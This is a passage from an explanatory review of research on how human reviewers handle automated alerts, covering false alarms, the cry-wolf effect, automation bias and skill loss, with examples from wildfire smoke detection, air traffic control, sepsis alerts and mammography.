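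Psychologists still disagree about whether observers become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal or only more reluctant to report one. Parasuraman (1979), in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention*, found a loss of ability mainly when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) questioned much of the later evidence for such a loss, arguing that observers in many experiments make so few false alarms that researchers can't distinguish lost ability from growing reluctance.

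Researchers also disagree about the cause. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching wears people out. Robertson and colleagues (1997) argued that monotonous tasks make people respond without thinking. Agencies should schedule more breaks if the problem is exhaustion, or give watchers more varied work if it is monotony.

These experiments are most relevant to someone who watches a camera feed or a landscape alongside a detector. New fires appear in view of any one camera far less often than 24 times an hour, so a person on a long night watch may well catch few of the fires the detector misses. The decline in vigilance is a weaker objection to using a reviewer who only filters alerts, because each alert draws the reviewer's attention to the smoke.

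### Fitting the load to the reviewer

The most direct way to prevent a backlog is to cap the number of alerts. The queue formula gives the cap. If each check takes one minute and an agency wants verdicts in three minutes on average, it can accept 40 alerts an hour. Matthews and colleagues report that FireWatch customers can specify a maximum number of false alarms per day, and the software's sensitivity is set to match.

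On a foggy morning, though, such a cap forces the threshold up, so a faint plume may go unreported. A system that raises few false alarms can still miss many fires. In the Australian trial, false alarms were not a problem for any system, but FireWatch reported only one of six forest fires that researchers lit, and its competitor Forest Watch reported none. A lookout on the same tower saw all six. The trial doesn't show whether the threshold, the cameras or the people checking the alerts were responsible for the misses.

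A fixed cap also stays the same however busy the reviewer is. Conklin and colleagues propose varying the cap with workload for submarine crews who monitor security alerts alongside other duties. Their system would estimate the crew's workload from data such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. At busy times it would hold back low-value alerts but keep them for audit. It would also regularly make someone review a sample of the alerts the software had handled. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

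Unless reviewers check a random sample of the alerts hidden by the cap, nobody will know how many of them are real, but rare events take a long time to show up in a small sample. If a system hides 1,000 alerts a day and two of them are real, a reviewer who checks 50 at random each day will find a real one about every ten days.

Another option is to keep every alert but check the most urgent first. If 57 alerts arrive each hour and the reviewer always takes the top-ranked third first, the average time to verdict for that third falls from 20 minutes to 2.4, while the average for the rest rises to 29. Ranking can't reduce the total waiting time unless some alerts are quicker to check than others. It also relies on the score, which is often low for early smoke. An agency could move alerts up the queue as they age, so that a faint plume doesn't stay at the bottom.

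*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) proposes labelling each hospital alarm with the probability that it is false, based on details such as the sensor's battery level and whether the patient has just moved. The method was tested only in a simulation with four patients, so it is unclear whether the labels would help nurses choose which alarms to answer.

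Grouping duplicates saves more work, because a reviewer can handle many alerts with one check. Herdt and colleagues describe an analysis of a three-day flood of alarms at an industrial plant, where two main alarms would have been enough. In the fog example, grouping could turn 180 flags into one item. The reviewer might then dismiss the whole group after looking at two or three images, and miss another that shows smoke rising in front of the fog.

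A short delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms that end by themselves. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67%. In the one San Francisco unit that monitored a particular change in the heart signal, 91% of the 6,196 alarms for that change lasted no more than a minute. But a one-minute delay would also have postponed the other 9%, some of which may have been urgent.

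Some sources of false alarms are known in advance, and staff can tell the detector to ignore them. One San Francisco patient's heart rate hovered just above the alarm limit of 130 beats a minute, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the repeated alarms for an irregular rhythm the patient was known to have. Such changes can be rare. In the gynaecological unit, staff had changed the limit for only 1.9% of vital-sign alarms. Herdt and colleagues warn that letting operators change limits sometimes leads to more missed events and gives them the extra job of managing settings.

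Exclusions also tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only means of detecting a particular attack technique. Some of these exclusions were surely still justified, and the study covers a shared collection rather than one company's live system. But people add exclusions to solve an immediate problem, and nobody has the job of checking later whether they are still needed.

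Camera networks face the same risk. Both FireWatch and Forest Watch let users exclude chimneys and prescribed burns. If the exclusion covers part of the image, it will also hide a new fire that starts there, or a prescribed burn that gets out of control. An expiry time would help, especially for a burn that should be over by evening.

Adding staff is the only remedy that hides no alerts, and it greatly shortens waits when a reviewer is near full capacity. With 57 alerts an hour, a second reviewer who shares the same queue cuts the average time to verdict from 20 minutes to 1.3. If each reviewer has a separate queue with half the alerts, the average is 1.9 minutes, because one may be idle while the other has a backlog. This favours a central team over several small ones, provided fog doesn't cover every region at once.

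Keeping an extra reviewer on duty around the clock is also expensive, because it takes more than four employees on 40-hour weeks, before counting holidays and sick leave. On most nights a smoke network may send so few alerts that even one reviewer has little to do. An agency might do better to keep one person on duty and have others on call for mornings when fog is forecast.

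## Do people stop responding after many false alarms?

A reviewer with time to check every alert may still stop taking alerts seriously if most turn out to be false. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Shlomo Breznitz, who popularized the idea in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, argued that each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. According to Wiczorek and Meyer, people showing the effect respond to fewer alerts and take longer to respond.

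Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding to an alert, from reliance, which is taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. This leads to the more specific prediction that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. After a hundred false smoke alerts, a reviewer should be slower to answer the next one but no more inclined to watch the raw feed.

### Matching responses to the alarm's record

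In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

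Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a student answers 25% of them at random, the student misses three-quarters of the real events and makes the right choice only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would at least catch all the real events.

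*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found more all-or-none behaviour. Its 56 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked containers that might be faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct. Participants practised with the system and then saw the true counts of its hits, misses and false alarms. They could not check the containers themselves.

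When at least 70% of alarms were right, people acted on nearly every alarm. When 10% were right, people acted on about 16% of alarms by the second half of the experiment. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms made sense under the experiment's rules, because participants lost two points for either a needless response or a missed fault. With equal penalties, responding is worthwhile only when the chance of a real fault is above 50%. A missed fire does far more harm than a needless look at a camera, so a reviewer who behaved like these participants would be making a mistake.

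### Do false alarms also damage trust in silence?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested both halves of the prediction. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group worked unaided, and another had an automated aid that was always right. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

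| Aid | Alerts that were true | Average response time when a true alert sounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | no alerts | 0.91 seconds (to the failure itself) |
| Always right | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 56% | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 100% | 0.37 seconds |

The students with many false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also slower and less accurate than students who had no aid, even though their aid caught every failure.

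As predicted, misses had no measurable effect on compliance. False alarms, however, did affect reliance on silence. The aid with many false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even in trials with no alarm, they steered worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and so come to see the whole system as unreliable. The digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, described earlier, counts against a simple version of that explanation, because false alarms and misses were equally easy to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm.

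Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms made people distrust the system's green lights, which meant it had detected no fault. Participants whose system raised the most false alarms were among the least likely to question its green lights, which were right 98% of the time. But the researchers varied the share of alarms that were false by changing how common faults were, so the green lights were also more reliable in the groups with more false alarms. That could have hidden a loss of trust caused by the false alarms.

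### Cheap checks and busy reviewers

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants check any container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, always gave the right answer, and kept the participant from working on another task.

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even in the group where nine in ten alarms were false, participants checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them. This group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Checking took time away from the other task, ordering chemicals. Participants in the three groups with the highest share of false alarms completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

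A third experiment, with 60 people, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, but this changed little. In a fourth, another 60 people had the shorter check and an extra task. Three of the twelve people in the group with 10% precision ignored more than nine alarms in ten. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

These conditions resemble a smoke reviewer's job in some ways. A precision of 10% is close to the 9% in the California example, and zooming in with a camera takes seconds. But a reviewer can look at a faint plume and still misjudge it, and the participants had minutes of experience with false alarms, while a reviewer may have years. The results suggest that a dispatcher with other urgent work is more likely to ignore alerts than an analyst whose only job is checking them.

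### Air traffic controllers

The strongest field evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where software warns that two aircraft may pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

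Controllers watch the radar anyway, so they don't depend on the alert to notice a conflict. They may also understand why an alert is false. For example, the software may project that a climbing aircraft will meet another when the controller has already told the pilot to level off. The alert is false, but it concerns the right aircraft and has an obvious cause. A smoke alert for a known geyser plume is similar. A false alert with no visible cause probably damages trust more, but the comparison of five facilities can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that controllers were already watching the radar.

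Comparing the five facilities with one another also wouldn't reveal whether controllers at all of them had become equally slow to respond.

Other counts of false alerts in air traffic control are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities, and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low, were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based partly on whether controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers ignored alerts that deserved a response.

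*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a West African system produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, about one a day, and that experts classified 313 of them as false. With only two true alerts, it would be nearly impossible to measure whether controllers had become slower to answer them.

### Driving experiments

Driving experiments give mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, beeps helped people spot hazards sooner in dashcam clips when every clip contained a hazard and no warning was false. A second experiment with 48 drivers added clips without hazards, and the warnings were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. The warnings did not speed up detection in either group, but these drivers found most hazards without help, which left little room for improvement.

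The number of false alarms may matter as well as the rate. Several earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about as often when the false-alarm rate was higher, but those drivers heard eight or fewer false alarms in a session. Drivers in the dashcam experiment heard at least 20.

Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, found that a single false alarm can make drivers slower to give way to a real emergency vehicle if it is the first alert they receive. In a simulator, 80 drivers each received three alerts about an approaching emergency vehicle, one of which was false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the first real emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the final alert, when both groups had experienced one true and one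 false alert, the difference had almost disappeared.

Nobody had told the drivers about the alert beforehand, so those who received a false one first may not have learned what it meant. If so, an agency could avoid part of the problem by showing new reviewers some confirmed fires before they start work. The quick recovery is less encouraging for a smoke network, because a reviewer there may see ten false alerts for every true one.

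### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognise early, so many hospitals use software that alerts clinicians to patients who may have it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model from the medical-records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Sepsis was present in 12% of the flagged stays, so a clinician would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

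That study measured the model's predictions, not how clinicians responded to them. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry et al., 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from another system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians therefore kept looking at the alerts even though they rejected most of them.

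Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. But the study did not assign patients to quick confirmation at random, so other factors may explain some or all of the difference. Clinicians may confirm the clearest cases fastest, and wards that respond quickly to alerts may give better care in other ways. The project's leader also founded a company that sells the technology.

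These studies can't establish whether clinicians respond to TREWS alerts because TREWS is more precise than Epic's model, since the studies took place in different hospitals and measured different things. TREWS also prompted clinicians to record a judgement on each alert, which may have encouraged them to respond.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) later tested Epic's model using only the scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected serious infection. On those scores, the model did little better than chance. This suggests that timing matters too, because an alert that arrives after the test is ordered may be correct but give the clinician no new information.

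Arabi and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that sepsis alerts can help. In a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, they switched on a simple rule-based alert in 45 hospital wards at different times. Hospital deaths within 90 days were about 15% lower, in relative terms, with the alert on. Staff must have acted on enough alerts to make a difference, but the result doesn't show whether their responses slowed as false alarms accumulated.

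### A disabled alarm on a fishing boat

In April 2016, the fishing boat Louisa flooded and sank off the coast of Scotland, and three of its crew drowned. The crew had switched off the boat's flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* (Houghton, Martinetti and Majumdar, 2024). The liferaft also failed to inflate, so the disabled alarm was not the only reason for the deaths.

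Checking this alarm was disruptive because someone had to wake up and look. Switching it off ended the interruptions but also prevented any true alarm from sounding. Laboratory studies of compliance rarely capture this, because participants usually can't turn the alarm off. An agency that measures only how quickly its reviewers answer alerts could overlook the same problem, for example if someone has muted one troublesome camera.

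### Police and burglar alarms

Some police forces have an official policy, called *verified response*, of not attending an automatic burglar alarm until a guard, witness or camera provides evidence of a crime. Sampson (2001) says in *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police, that 94% to 98% of burglar-alarm calls are false. Salt Lake City adopted verified response in 2000, and its police reported that alarm dispatches fell by about 90%.

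Seattle did the same in 2024. Its police said fewer than 4% of about 13,000 alarm calls in the previous year had led to an arrest or a crime report. That figure may understate real break-ins, because an alarm that scares off a burglar may leave nothing to report.

The effect on crime is much less certain. Salt Lake City's police reported no rise in burglary, but burglary rates change for many reasons, so one city's before-and-after figures can't isolate the effect of the policy. Police do get more time for other calls, but the victim of a real burglary has to wait for someone else to confirm it before police respond.

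Verified response differs from the cry-wolf effect because the police announce it and can make exceptions, such as for panic buttons. It also gives someone else the job of checking alarms. In wildfire detection, an agency has a similar arrangement if it accepts only alerts that a camera company's analysts have confirmed.

### Telling reviewers how often the detector is wrong

One possible remedy is to tell reviewers the false-alarm rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a university to find mines in sonar images of the seafloor. A detector drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. At one setting, it flagged 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines; at the other, it flagged 24% and missed 10%.

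Half the participants heard the false-alarm rate before using each setting. They trusted the detector more than the others did and were about equally willing to report a mine in both settings. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily in the setting with more alarms, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. But even in that setting, 79% of the alerts were true, so there may have been too few false alarms to discourage anyone.

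Knowing the rate didn't help participants tell mines from other objects. They were correct about 81% or 82% of the time with the detector and 84% of the time in the later of two sessions without it.

The instructions also told participants to expect false alarms in 12% or 24% of trials, but those were shares of the mine-free images. Such images made up half the trials, so the correct figures were 6% and 12%. A fire agency could mislead its reviewers much more badly by quoting a false alarm rate per image. Reviewers need to know the share of alerts that are false, preferably broken down by camera and weather.

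Telling people accurately how often a system is wrong won't necessarily make them respond more often. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the participants who ignored nearly all their alarms had seen exactly how often the system was wrong. If an agency tells reviewers that 90% of alerts are false, it should also explain why the other 10% make checking worthwhile.

How an agency describes a detector's weaknesses can also affect how people respond to it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment with 40 people who used an aid to look for cancer. When the aid was wrong, those who had read about its drawbacks made fewer false alarms than those who had read about its benefits. The statistical evidence for the difference was fairly weak.

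Feedback on individual decisions may work better than a general error rate. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with help from an automated aid. When the aid was right 90% of the time, the students used it too little, and feedback after each decision improved their use of it and their results. When the aid was right only 70% of the time, which made it less accurate than the students, feedback didn't stop them from relying on it.

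Wildfire reviewers can easily get feedback on the alerts they confirm, because a crew reports what it finds, but feedback on the alerts they dismiss is harder to get. If a reviewer dismisses a faint plume and someone phones in the fire 20 minutes later, the reviewer may never learn that the plume came from that fire unless the agency compares its alert records with its fire reports.

### Alerts that show how likely the event is

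A graded alert shows how likely the event is, for example with a percentage or separate signals for "possible" and "probable". Reviewers can then respond quickly to the most likely events without treating the rest as equally urgent. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that graded alerts improve decisions when people have no other information to check.

Extra alert levels may help less when people can look for themselves. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a steering task while watching a display for conflicts with other aircraft. A system with three alert levels worked no better than one with two. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but steered better, presumably because they spent less time on the alerts.

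In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but showing participants the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

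A weather forecaster can check whether it freezes on about 30% of the nights given a 30% chance of freezing. Sandireddy warned that smoke detectors' scores often don't correspond to actual probabilities in this way, so an agency would first need to compare past scores with what reviewers and crews found. Faint early smoke also tends to score low, so a graded system may label a fire unlikely when an early response would help most.

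Suppose a detector sorts the 110 daily alerts in the California example into a high grade of 15 alerts, including seven fires, and a low grade of 95, including three. Nearly half the high-grade alerts would be real, so reviewers would have good reason to keep answering them promptly. Only about 3% of the low-grade alerts would be real, and reviewers who got used to dismissing them would miss three of the day's ten fires. In the earlier cost example, that rate was still high enough to justify another look on the quiet day.

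## When do reviewers trust the detector too much?

A reviewer who trusts the detector too much can confirm a false alarm (a *commission error*) or overlook a real event that the detector missed (an *omission error*). For example, a dispatcher with the raw feed on a second screen may not notice a smoke plume because the detector drew no box around it.

### Agreement doesn't prove over-reliance

Reviewers who agree with the detector 98% of the time aren't necessarily trusting it too much, because it may be right that often. Agreement with a false alarm is also weak evidence of over-reliance, since the image may be hard to judge even without the detector. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 out of 100 false alarms. If equally skilled reviewers would have called 25 of the same images smoke without seeing the detector's boxes, the detector accounts for only five of the errors. To show over-reliance,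 a study has to establish that the reviewer would have done better alone, or that evidence on the screen contradicted the detector.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. People may follow a system they don't much trust because doing so saves time or seems less risky.

Someone who changes their mind after seeing the AI's answer isn't necessarily over-relying on it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram. Their answers divided fairly evenly into three groups: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their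 confidence in the reading, the main reason was trust in the AI.

In a SAFECOMP 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people make these errors. A manager who assumes the reviewer was too trusting will probably order more training, which won't help if the cause was another task that kept the reviewer looking elsewhere.

### Two experiments in simulated cockpits

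In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

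After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose software varied in reliability. Some of the constant group had poor software, so predictability may discourage checking even when a detector isn't especially good. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was.

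*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error, and Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

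| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while students without it saw nearly all of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

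Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better by five than students without it. The abstract of the published paper reports that students without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, it would have stopped helping below about 80% accuracy.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

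### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment with AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

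| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

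These figures probably overstate the effect in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and gave wrong ratings for 30% of the second set. Its ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The experiment also compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. It didn't compare readings with and without the AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly alone.

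Two later experiments had the same people read the same images with and without a real AI product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. The software gave a false alarm on half the scans. Each radiologist read half the scans with the AI and half without, then swapped at least four weeks later.

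The three least experienced readers were the most affected. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the spots it had wrongly marked were harmless. With the AI, they were certain in only seven. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a difference that could easily be chance, and the three very experienced readers stayed at 19.

Overall, readers found 97% of aneurysms with the software and 88% without it, took about a quarter less time, and had the same rate of false positives. The least experienced readers went from finding 69% to all of them, but their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%. With so few readings, this drop could also be due to chance.

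Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Better images wouldn't change that decision, because the radiologists had already reached the right conclusion about the finding.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers respond to an AI's misses as well as its false alarms. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

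In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something harmless. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers called suspicious without the AI. Only two did when the image had three AI marks on it. The marks had low suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

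The AI round always came second, which leaves some doubt about the AI's effect. Readers who had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by then would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The test set was also unusual because the AI had missed 14 of its 40 cancers.

Together with Kim and colleagues' results, this suggests that experienced people are fairly good at rejecting a detector's false alarms but much worse at noticing what it missed. A false alarm at least points the reader to the error. Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced readers did follow wrong suggestions, but they were choosing a category on a scale, and that judgment may be easier to sway than a decision about whether a visible spot is an aneurysm.

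A larger experiment found no such harm. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with AI support. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, and their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ with and without the AI, according to Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*. The improvement was a 4% rise in a measure that covers every possible threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious.

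Averages like these can hide over-reliance because they combine the few cases the AI got wrong with the many it got right. The readers also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That speeds up the search when the AI has marked the right place, but it could make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

### Attention, expertise and instruction

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of this research attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. When people have several tasks, they favour the ones they must do by hand and look less at the one the machine is doing. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes supporting eye-tracking studies, in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Moving that display to the centre of the screen made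 no difference.

Checking a reliable detector less often can be sensible, because checking takes time from other work. Some researchers therefore call people complacent only if they checked less often than they should have, given how reliable the system was. Otherwise every missed failure would count as complacency, even after a reasonable amount of checking.

When readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues examined cancers the AI had missed, their eyes settled on points in the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That 6% drop seems too small for reduced attention alone to explain why their sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

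According to the summary of their review in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts make these errors and that training or instructions don't prevent them. A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report partly supports this and partly qualifies it. In that experiment, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs with an imperfect aid. Researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group about both kinds of error and how to avoid them.

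| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the two errors, and you must check | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. It had no measurable effect on omission errors, perhaps because nothing on the screen reminds people of the lesson when the aid misses something. Neither ordering students to check nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a reliable difference.

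Adding a second person didn't help either; pairs of students overlooked about as many events as students working alone. In each pair, one student flew while the other shared the monitoring and worked through multiplication problems. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of real pilots, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison. A fire agency therefore shouldn't assume that two dispatchers sharing a screen will catch much more than one.

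### Losing the ability to check

In the experiments above, over-reliance appears within minutes or hours. Over months, reviewers who always work with a detector may also become worse at working without one.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help find them. When working without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

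The doctors may have lost skill, but the study only observed ordinary practice, so it can't rule out other explanations. The patients examined without AI may have been different in the later period, or the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to having AI search too. Doctors who have lost skill need retraining, while those who are searching less carefully might recover as soon as someone points it out.

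Gan and Gan offer a mathematical model of how an organisation could lose checking ability even if its managers saw the loss coming. They measure how well someone separates errors from harmless cases with a quantity called *d*′, from signal detection theory. The square of *d*′ is a sum of separate contributions:

*d*′² = baseline ability + trained skill + the automated checker

Reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases detect a share Φ(*d*′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the baseline contributes 0.25 to *d*′² and trained skill contributes 2.46. Without the checker, *d*′ is √2.71, or about 1.65, and reviewers detect 50% of errors. A checker that contributes another 6.25 raises *d*′ to about 2.99 and detection to 91%.

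Skill improves detection less when the checker is good. If the baseline and existing skill add up to 0.73, two more units of skill raise detection from 53% to 72% with a weak checker that contributes 2.25. With a strong checker that contributes 16, the same two units add less than half a percentage point. Managers who compare that gain with the cost of practice will cut practice. Skill then fades, because people lose some of it in every period unless they renew it.

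| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected with the checker | When it first fails | After ten periods of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%). It does worse mainly early in each failure. In a fire agency, that could be the afternoon when the software goes down and staff have to find smoke in the raw feeds.

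Retraining takes too long to cover that gap. If skill fades by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, an agency needs to start with 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then (1/0.9³ = 1.37).

These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If a tool instead makes an expert's skill more valuable, improving it doesn't necessarily lead to less practice. The calculation also starts when staff know that the checker has failed. If a detector gradually got worse without anyone noticing, staff would keep relying on it.

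### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy is for reviewers to reach their own conclusion before they see the detector's. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest way to guard against anchoring on someone else's answer, though his recommendation is professional advice rather than a test result.

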